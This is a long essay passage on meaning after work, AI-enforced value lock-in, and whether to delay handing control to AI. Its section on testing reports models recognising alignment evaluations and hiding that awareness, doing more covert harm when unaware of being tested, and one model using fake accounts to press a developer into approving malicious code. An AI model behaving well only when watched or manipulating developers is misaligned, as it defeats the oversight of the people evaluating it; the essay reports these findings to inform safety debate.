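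All these trials tested what extra money did for people who mostly still worked, knew the payments would end, and had neighbours who got nothing. The OpenResearch result is a reason to doubt that an income would make up for whatever else people lost, but it doesn't show how much they would lose.

### A life of games

John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He holds that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy it. He argued in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, an essay from the same year, that each person gains by taking a job and competing for a better one, but when everybody does this they end up with insecure contracts, domineering employers and little time to imagine living differently.

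Jacobs found that 81 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs and only 26 per cent valued them mainly for the money. Danaher can accept this, since his complaint is about the system, not how people feel in it. *Is Being Employed Always Better for Mental Wellbeing Than Being Unemployed?* partly supports him, finding that bad jobs and unemployment have a similar link with poor mental health. But AI no longer threatens mainly the bad jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 417 occupations and finds that the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying and meaningful in data from 2013, but that this was no longer true by 2023.

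Danaher saw a paradox in this, because machines good enough to end paid work would probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, which people might have hoped to pursue with their freedom. Many people do hope to do something like this. Among those who valued their work for its own sake, 57 per cent told Jacobs they would turn to volunteering or caring for others if they had an income but could no longer do their job.

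Danaher proposed that people should withdraw into games. He started from the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but agrees to use a club. Danaher added that a game must be trivial, meaning nothing of wider importance depends on who wins. The skills and friendships people develop through games are still real.

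His best argument is that people flourish when they master something difficult for its own sake, as a chess player or a furniture maker does. Having to earn a living pushes them towards whatever sells. A world of games would keep the standards of craft and remove the need to sell. Chess is good evidence that this can work, because people still devote their lives to it decades after computers overtook the best human players.

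One reply is that making things other people need often helps craftspeople keep their standards high. A carpenter learns a great deal when a customer's chair breaks. Danaher also considered the complaint that a life of games is impoverished because it leaves the pursuit of knowledge and the relief of suffering to machines. He answered that people might have a duty to stand aside if machines did these things better and human effort got in the way. That seems right, but it shows only that people should sometimes accept the loss.

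### Achievement that has to matter

Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), went further than Danaher and asked what people would live for if nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguished two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. In deep redundancy, people don't need to make an effort even for their own benefit, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept and an AI could edit a new language into their brains. Bostrom thought a good culture of leisure could largely solve the problem of shallow redundancy. The redundancy scenario requires only shallow redundancy, since people in the comfortable town may still have to practise the piano if they want to play it.

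Bostrom's case for optimism is that even if lives had less meaning in a world where nobody was needed, they could be so rich in pleasure, beauty and understanding that people would be better off overall. AI could also set people challenges that stretched them, which he called artificial purpose. As Hammerton points out, this conclusion depends on how to weigh meaning against pleasure, which Bostrom never explained.

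The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed at the good in a way that produces something of value. A thought experiment makes this view attractive. A scientist spends ten years developing a vaccine, then learns that an AI had the formula all along and withheld it to give her something to do. She enjoyed the work and became very good at it, and the vaccine saves lives. She would probably still feel cheated, because the world would have been no worse off without her. It would even have been better off, since people fell ill while the AI withheld the formula.

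That last point is awkward for anyone who wants to protect achievement by holding machines back. The scientist's work can make a difference only if other people go without help the machines could have given them. Few would think her sense of purpose was worth that.

Bostrom replied to Metz that people could still direct their lives at the good by loving and appreciating it, and asked why that would not be enough. For many people it probably would be, but admiring a cure is different from finding one. In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, Danaher accepted that a meaningful life must make some positive difference to the world, but argued that people could do this inside a virtual world by helping and befriending one another. He also counted developing one's own skills and virtues as making a difference. Metz's supporters could fairly object that this makes the condition much easier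 to meet, since someone who got better at a solitary computer game would meet it.

Friendship is the stronger part of his answer. A grieving woman may want her brother beside her even if an AI would say wiser things. He matters to her because of who he is, so a more capable helper doesn't replace him. People could still need one another in this way however good machines became, unless they came to prefer the machines' company. Some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that a few people may already prefer it.

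AI could make people unnecessary for discovery. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes Gregory Conti's fear that AI will take away the achievements through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. It replies that each solved problem raises new questions, so AI may inspire ambitious people to go further. This reply is good only as long as people can help answer the new questions, and AI may answer those first too.

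### A share in deciding

Danaher also hoped that people freed from work would have more time for politics, like the leisured classes of ancient Greece and Rome. But the leisured men of Athens governed the city, while slaves did much of the work. In the redundancy scenario, people would have leisure without power. A parliament's debates are a game, by Danaher's definition, if its votes change nothing important. He listed domination by technology among the threats to human flourishing, so his utopia can't be used to defend comfortable disempowerment.

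An AI can make a mathematician redundant by proving the theorem first, but it can't make townspeople redundant in governing themselves, because even a better decision wouldn't be their own. If it matters that people choose their own future, they would still be needed for that one serious task after machines had taken over everything else. They could also use their power to protect other things they cared about, for instance by keeping human teachers or leaving some scientific questions for people to work on.

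It is hard to know how much a say in public decisions is worth to any one person. One vote among millions almost never changes a result, and many people who could vote don't bother. Research on retirement and motherhood shows that people do better when they can choose how to live, but those are private choices, and a kind AI government could allow plenty of them. The research that Chan and colleagues review doesn't isolate what happens to comfortable people who lose their say in public decisions. The closest evidence comes from the Gulf states, but it compares public employees with private ones, and neither group has much political power.

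### How much of the catastrophe claim this supports

Suppose no longer being needed permanently lowered everyone's life satisfaction from 7 out of 10 to 6. That drop is more than three times the gain unemployed Germans got from retiring. If welfare is proportional to the score, each life would lose about a seventh of its value. Even if every later generation lost as much, the total loss would be far below half the future's value, which is the lower of Greaves's two thresholds.

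The result depends on where a life starts to be worth living. If that point is at 5 instead of 0, the same fall from 7 to 6 would halve the value of each life. But this conclusion holds only if people never adapt, unemployment still carries a stigma once jobs are gone, and nothing else about a much richer world makes up for the loss. The evidence from retirees makes it unlikely that all three are true.

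The evidence therefore applies to people alive when control is lost, especially those who lose their work while others still have theirs. The loss could be serious for them, and fatal for some. Their great-grandchildren, who would never have known anyone with a job, might not miss work.

Someone could object that satisfaction surveys are the wrong measure, because a humanity that discovers and builds nothing has wasted its future however content it feels. No survey could refute that, but if achievement has value whoever produces it, AI systems might produce more of it than people ever could. If only human achievement counts, most of the loss comes from automation and would occur even if people kept control of their machines and let them do all the work.

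## Value lock-in under AI rule and under human rule

People born long after the last job disappeared might not miss work, but they would still live with whatever moral mistakes their ancestors built into society. If a value lock-in included those mistakes, nobody could ever correct them.

William MacAskill compared present society to molten glass in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). People can still change its shape, but it might cool and set, and the result might be beautiful or deformed. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the claims behind this image contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history tends to be plastic early and rigid later.

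If the Roman Empire had found a way to make its values permanent in the second century, a citizen with a house, public baths and free grain might have been quite happy about it. But no later generation could have decided that slavery was wrong and ended it. Citizens could live comfortably under a terrible order because the people who suffered most had no say.

Present societies are probably making serious moral mistakes too, since it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Adelstein quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubted that any past society had avoided systematic discrimination, needless wars and official torture. The people in the comfortable town might live very well while the machines that supported them ran on digital minds that suffered. If such minds vastly outnumbered people, a lock-in that ignored them could destroy most of the future's value even if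 every person stayed comfortable.

Lock-in also appeals to people who have lost power. They would have no way to insist on their pensions, so they might want a guarantee of payment that no later government or AI could repeal. But whatever could make that guarantee permanent could also make a bad law permanent.

### How AI could hold values in place

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in detail how lock-in could work in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They focus on whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

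The values would first have to survive. Writing preserves only a little of what an author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A computer could store a whole mind, such as a copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases at length with an institution's founders. Later officials could then ask it what the founders would have wanted.

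Digital storage also allows almost perfect copying. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03 per cent, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies on different continents would protect them from anything short of a worldwide disaster.

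The founders would also need officials to carry out their wishes. Human officials grow old, have ambitions of their own and sometimes join rebellions. AI officials would not age, and developers might be able to give them only the institution's goals. But an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values. Human values seem to consist of many intuitions and habits of thought that experience can alter, and an AI's values might be similar.

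Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original AI unchanged in storage. For a difficult case, the institution would start several fresh copies, describe the case differently to each, and let them discuss it. Fresh copies could also check long-serving officials. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court interprets the US Constitution. If some new argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop its AI systems from ever hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy altogether, which would cut it off from arguments that might show it was wrong.

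Finally, the institution would need to have no serious rival. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because it lost a war. A world government, or an alliance that dominated everyone else, would not have to fear invasion, and an army of loyal machines would not take part in a coup. Such a regime could even afford to have an AI watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues noted that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall far. They also thought so much surveillance was probably unnecessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission, which most people would never try.

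All this requires developers to solve alignment, though perhaps only an easier version of it. The AI would not have to be smarter than people, and a government without competitors could use slow and expensive checks. If developers fail even at the easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, possibly with values that are just as permanent.

### How long such an order might last

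If an order has the same chance p of being overturned every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over long periods, small differences in p can greatly change that chance.

| Yearly chance of being overturned | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

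An order with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year lasts a century on average, about as long as the Aztec empire. It could do great harm in that time, but if civilisation has a million years ahead of it, even a thousand wasted years are only 0.1 per cent of its future. Such an order would be an existential catastrophe only if it did something its successors could not undo. If the annual chance were one in a million, the order would last a million years on average, and most of the future could be lost.

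No government starts out that secure, but it may not need to. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is safe for 10 years uses them to make itself safe for the next 20, and then for the next 40. *What is existential security* quotes a similar calculation by Toby Ord about humanity's survival. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent this century and fell by a tenth each century after that, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever would be about 90 per cent. The same arithmetic works for a dictatorship's yearly risk of being overthrown. If that risk stayed at 1 per cent, the dictatorship would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. If it could cut the risk by a tenth every year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling.

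Robin Hanson doubts that value lock-in would work. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can already outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it "rots". He thinks MacAskill's scenario requires a single AI to overtake the rest of the world very suddenly, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects that AI to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

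Firms and software are imperfect comparisons, because hardly any firm has tried to stay the same. A company that needed a program from 1995 to behave exactly as it did then could keep an old computer running, though the program would become less and less useful. A regime that refused to learn might decline in the same way, but it would fall only if a rival existed to take advantage. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether one power, or one agreement among powers, will come to dominate the world.

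It is also unclear how much difference immortal rulers would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since most lose power in other ways. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

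Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history, and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

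Even someone who doubts all this has reason to worry. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI-enforced order would have a 1 per cent risk of falling each year, and a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk would be one in a million. They should then put the chance of the order lasting a thousand years at about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the second possibility.

### Human rulers could do it too

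An AI that took power might keep its own goals in place forever, but AI could hold human values in place just as well. A contented majority could vote for a constitution and have AI enforce it, and a single dictator could have AI enforce his own wishes.

MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been Stalin. A later dictator who could design the next generation, whether digital or biological, might not need secret police, because he could give everyone a sincere love of the regime. Visitors would find a happy population and no sign of oppression.

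A majority's values could become locked in without a dictator or even a vote. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. Moral progress may depend on similar generational turnover. If parents and developers could choose what new minds would value, most would probably choose values close to those of their own time, and one source of new moral ideas would be lost.

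MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in without an existential catastrophe, and that people can influence the long-term future by shaping them.

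Keeping people in charge does not prevent lock-in. It might make lock-in more tempting, because people who believe in their values have a reason to protect them from whoever comes next. A liberal democracy, for example, might think it reckless to leave any chance of a future fascist takeover. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution that they could not change if they later changed their own mind. Human societies also contain people who disagree, and every generation brings more of them. These are advantages over a single AI with fixed goals, but only as long as nobody uses AI to remove them.

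### Can opinions settle without anyone fixing them?

AI might narrow people's values even if nobody intends it to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which AI models learn opinions from people, repeat those opinions to them, and then learn again from the people they have influenced.

They began with a mathematical model. A group of people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each has some evidence and tells an AI what they think. The AI combines the answers and reports back. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI learns from these more confident opinions, and the next round begins. The loop amplifies itself if

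(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.05, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 0.25 and the group eventually finds the right answer. If both rise to 0.2, the product is 4 and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. The model leaves out conversation between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns from other sources.

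Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' starting opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which had been given all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents ended up clustered near one extreme. This result shows how language models behave when instructed to trust an authority, and people are often more stubborn than that.

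The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in the users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop was real, variety should start to fall faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of the model, trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches for which they had data.

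Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety in these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for other influences, variety fell on all six of their measures after updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops happened. People may bring different tasks to a model once it improves. What people type to a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe.

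Even if the loop is real, less varied messages fall far short of lock-in. Someone whose opinions have drifted towards a chatbot's can still read an old book or argue with a neighbour. The loop would be more dangerous if AI also produced most news and entertainment, as it might in the redundancy scenario, because people would then have less independent evidence to correct their opinions.

### Must values either freeze or drift?

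Adelstein uses the fear of lock-in to defend a handover to AI that reflects on moral questions. He argues that over very long periods, values will either stay roughly the same or change a great deal. Keeping them the same would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. But if values change, the values of the distant future will seem alien to us whether humans or AI are in charge. He concludes that the prospect of alien values isn't a reason to reject a reflective AI.

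This is an effective argument against wanting the future to share our present opinions. But not all change is equally alien, because it matters how the change comes about. An English merchant in 1700 would have found many present attitudes barbarous or bizarre, but he might have accepted some of them after hearing the arguments and meeting the people concerned. He would have had no such reason to accept values that had spread only because the groups that held them grew fastest. Adelstein himself worries about this second kind of change, since he expects values left alone to drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently.

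His own proposal avoids the dilemma, because a reflective AI's values would change for good reasons. Adelstein doubts that people could manage the same, since they seldom act on moral arguments when doing so is demanding. The abolition of slavery is evidence that they sometimes do, but MacAskill thinks slavery might never have ended without a fairly small number of early abolitionists. If so, moral progress may depend heavily on luck.

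Lock-in can also be partial. If the Egyptians had locked in only a ban on torture, few people would object. Adelstein replies that fixing only the most important human values amounts to his own compromise over the solar system. But people could limit lock-in by subject instead of by territory, making a few protections permanent everywhere, including for digital minds, and leaving everything else open to argument.

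### Fixing the rules for change

A more ambitious answer is to make the procedure for revising values permanent but leave the values open. In Ord's version, the "long reflection", humanity would first reduce existential risk to a low level, then take as long as it needed to work out what it wanted before doing anything irreversible, such as remaking human biology. MacAskill once suggested that perhaps 10 billion people might debate such questions for 10,000 years.

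In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues more generally that society should aim for a good waystation instead of a final destination, much as a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still see the point of an education. At the waystation, catastrophe would be very unlikely, many futures would remain possible, and better arguments would tend to win. He told Wiblin in February 2026 that trying to lock in today's best guesses risks also locking in errors that people cannot yet see.

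Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can be changed only by a few approved means, such as voting or moral reflection. The technology for lock-in could enforce this arrangement. People would then have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox".

Reaching that point may require the decisions that people wanted to postpone. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports this objection, and Hanson develops it in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He thinks only a powerful world government could prevent large irreversible changes for centuries, because such changes usually come from many small choices that add up over decades. People who grew up under that government might see endless discussion as the ideal way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group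 could keep it going forever. Ord had in mind something far milder, with only the binding international rules needed to keep humanity safe. But such limited rules would probably not stop the gradual changes Hanson describes.

The restrictions might also affect what people conclude. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who get the facts wrong in war, trade and engineering suffer for it. If a long reflection suppressed war and economic growth, beliefs could spread because they were enjoyable or made their holders look good. The essay claims that this has already happened more in universities than in business. That comparison is contentious, since tobacco companies made good profits during the decades they spent denying that their product caused cancer. But the wider point is plausible, because people who never face the consequences of an idea have less reason to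 examine it.

The essay's more specific objection is that two parts of MacAskill's plan conflict. He wanted people to be able to move freely between societies, because the places they choose are probably better in some way. He also suggested limiting the population of any one country so that it could not conquer the others. A country that reached its limit would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

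Any procedure also has to specify who takes part and what they may change. The US Constitution of 1787 included an amendment procedure, but it forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Enslaved people had no say in amendments. The country used the procedure to abolish slavery in 1865, but only after a civil war had broken the power of the slaveholding states.

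An order with AI soldiers and no rival would never lose such a war. Its rules would therefore need to give those left out a peaceful way to demand a part in the process, and its AI systems would need to obey the result. Adelstein suggests a similar legal process, like a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control after an early handover. Digital minds would need a comparable process if people stayed in charge. Someone would have to decide who may bring a claim and who judges it, so neither arrangement would be neutral, but either would leave more room to correct a mistake than a fixed list of members.

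## Irreversibility and the worth of waiting

Even someone who expects AI successors to be good has a reason to keep people in charge for now. People can hand over control later, but once they do, they may never get it back, and without it they could not correct the mistake of choosing the wrong AI.

Someone who is unsure whether people govern better than AI can still accept this argument if they expect to learn more and think a handover would be harder to undo than a delay.

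### Forests and power stations

Economists worked out the reasoning in the 1970s while studying wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop an area, for instance by logging an old forest. Suppose logging looks slightly better on average. If the planner waits, logging is still possible next year, but a logged forest can't be restored if people later turn out to value it very highly. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who does not mind risk should count the lost chance to learn against logging.

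The same year, the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average, and then choose as if those averages were certain, make irreversible choices too often.

Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in 2018, giving option value as his basic reason for preferring an aligned AI even to a successor that would probably be good. Adelstein's six conditions for a handover also assume that people have time to check first.

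The argument for waiting is weaker when waiting also has permanent effects. Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) that this happens with pollution. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to act early, but money spent on a clean power station can't be recovered if the problem turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. For AI, the strength of the argument depends largely on whether delay could itself do permanent harm.

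### Working out the option value

Option value is the expected value of choosing after learning, minus the value of the best choice people could make now:

Option value = E[max V(a, s)] − max E[V(a, s)]

Here V(a, s) is the value of making choice a when the facts turn out to be s, E is the average over what the facts might be, and max is the highest value among the available choices. In the first term people learn the facts before they choose, while in the second they have to choose first.

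In an invented example, keeping control for good is worth 60. Handing over is worth 100 if the AI is a good successor and 0 if it is a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Anyone who had to decide today would keep control, since a handover is worth only 50 on average. If people could learn the truth first, they would hand over to a good AI and refuse a bad one:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

The option value is therefore 80 − 60 = 20. If waiting carries a risk r of losing everything, it is worth (1 − r) × 80, which is more than 60 as long as r is below 25 per cent. Only extra risk counts towards this limit, because the figure of 60 already allows for the ordinary dangers of human rule, which people would face anyway if they kept control for good. Building possible successors to study them would add to the risk, because one might escape.

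Nobody will learn for certain whether an AI is good, so suppose people have a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, for good and bad AIs alike. An AI that passes has an 80 per cent chance of being good, which makes a handover worth 80. If the AI fails, people keep control and get 60. Half of all AIs will pass, so waiting for the result is worth 70 on average. With a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, handing over to an AI that passes is worth 60, the same as keeping control, so people gain nothing by waiting.

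| Chance that the AI is good | Accuracy of the test | Value of choosing now | Value of choosing after the test | Highest risk worth taking |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100% | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 60 | 70 | 14% |
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 90% | 100% | 90 | 96 | 6% |
| 90% | 80% | 90 | 90 | 0% |

Optimists have less reason to wait. Someone who gives the AI a 90 per cent chance of being good would hand over control today and expect a value of 90. Learning the truth first would raise this only to 96, which justifies at most a 6 per cent risk from waiting. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time would not change this person's decision, because an AI that failed it would still have a 69 per cent chance of being good. The test would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time for a bad result to change the decision.

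The optimist should be more patient if a bad handover could be worse than an empty universe, for example by creating vast numbers of suffering digital minds. If a bad AI is worth −100 instead of 0, a handover today is worth 80, and the tolerable risk from waiting rises from 6 to 17 per cent.

There will always be one more test to run, so people also need a way to decide when to stop. In the 50 per cent case, each percentage point of test accuracy above 60 adds half a unit of value. Suppose another year of research carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. Improving the test from 80 to 85 per cent would add 2.5 units, while the risk would remove about 0.7, so people should wait. Improving it only from 98 to 98.5 per cent would add a quarter of a unit, less than the roughly 0.8 lost to the risk, so they should decide with the test they have.

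### How much does waiting teach?

The most direct way to learn about an AI is to put it where it could misbehave and see what it does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests, called alignment evaluations, before companies release their models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well in such a test, it might still misbehave when it thinks nobody is checking.

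An honest person also notices when they are being examined, so the figure doesn't show that the model was pretending. Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence that this awareness matters. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, a testing organisation, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Models may also suspect a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

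During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested. Anyone deciding whether to hand control to AI would need to know which it was.

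In the worst case, a single test could provide little evidence that an AI is good, because a bad AI may suspect it is being tested. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is equally likely to be good or bad, that a good one always passes, and that a bad one fails only when it does not suspect a test. If a bad AI suspects the test 96 per cent of the time, it will pass 96 per cent of the time, so a pass raises the chance that an AI is good only from 50 to 51 per cent. A hundred independent tests would catch 98 per cent of bad AIs, but a model that is suspicious by habit would probably suspect most of the hundred, so they would not be independent.

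An AI that can never rule out that it is being tested has a reason to behave well in ordinary use too. But it would lose that reason once it commanded the army and the courts, because it could then be sure it was no longer being tested.

Waiting could even leave people knowing less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concluded that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If models become harder to monitor faster than researchers get better at monitoring them, the available test will be less accurate next year than it is now. In a letter described in Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will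 be adequate for much more capable systems.

So postponing a handover may not be enough while AI itself advances rapidly. Dario Amodei has argued for slowing AI down so that safety research can catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

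Some of the questions people need to answer are not about any particular model, such as which kinds of machine can be conscious and what people want the future to contain. People could use the time gained by waiting to study and debate them. These questions do not get harder each time a company releases a more capable system, although people may rely more and more on AI to answer them.

### Deaths during a delay

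About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million preventable deaths. Losses of this kind are one of Barnett's main reasons for opposing a long pause.

A year's delay loses 60 million of the 8 billion people now alive, or 0.75 per cent. If only those people count, the delay is justified only if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by at least 0.75 percentage points. A cut of one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16 months. A century's delay, as in Barnett's example of the cure for ageing, would need a cut of 75 points.

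This calculation favors AI by assuming that AI would end death as soon as it arrived. If AI prevented only half of those deaths, the break-even figure would halve. Counting future generations changes the answer far more.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Such a long delay could be worthwhile partly because the physical loss from waiting is small. Galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but Toby Ord estimated the loss at only about one part in five billion a year.

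In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asked what would be best for people who already exist. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that people might reasonably accept quite a high chance of catastrophe. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. People would probably learn more from each month of a pause at that stage than from a month of an earlier one, because they could study the actual system they were about to trust.

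Neither calculation quite fits the redundancy scenario, because comfortable disempowerment need not kill anyone. A delay that prevented only this kind of disempowerment would save no lives, so justifying it requires caring about self-government or about the rest of the future.

The deaths are also a reason to develop AI quickly, which is different from letting it govern. If a human government had the same medicines, keeping control would lose only the extra lives that an AI government would save. That number may be well above zero, since human governments can be slow to approve treatments and often neglect the poor. If it is a million a year, another year of human control would need to cut the chance of everyone's death by only 0.0125 percentage points to offset those deaths, a sixtieth of the earlier figure.

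Even a pause in developing new models would not stop all progress. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. Its columnist thought existing AI could still drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres. If so, part of the benefit would arrive on time, and the pause would cause fewer deaths than the simple sum implies.

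### Losing the chance to choose

People who wait may find that somebody else has decided for them. A less careful developer could build a worse AI that seizes power, or a dictator could use obedient AI to make his rule permanent. People could also lose control gradually, before anyone has compared the possible successors.

If waiting adds a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the total risk reaches about 6 per cent after three years and 25 per cent after a little over 14. If a perfect test arrived at the end, waiting would be worthwhile for up to about three years for the optimist in the example, and up to about 14 for someone who thought the odds were even. They could agree about every danger and still disagree about how long to wait, because they started with different levels of trust in the AI.

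The option is also worth less if people would not use it well. Suppose they learn that the AI is good but still have an even chance of refusing it, out of pride or because their leaders want to keep their jobs. Choosing later is then worth 70 instead of 80. If they were certain to refuse, it would be worth 60, and they would gain nothing by learning the truth. Adelstein expects people to ignore moral advice they don't like, so he has reason to value the option less than Christiano does.

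People might also get worse while they waited. If the value of human rule had fallen from 60 to 40 by the time they learned the truth, choosing then would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Waiting would still be better in this example, but by a smaller margin. Someone who expected a steep decline might prefer to hand over control while reasonable people could still set the terms.

### What a six-week delay bought

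In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

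Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was probably a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic stopped one training run and continued the rest of its research.

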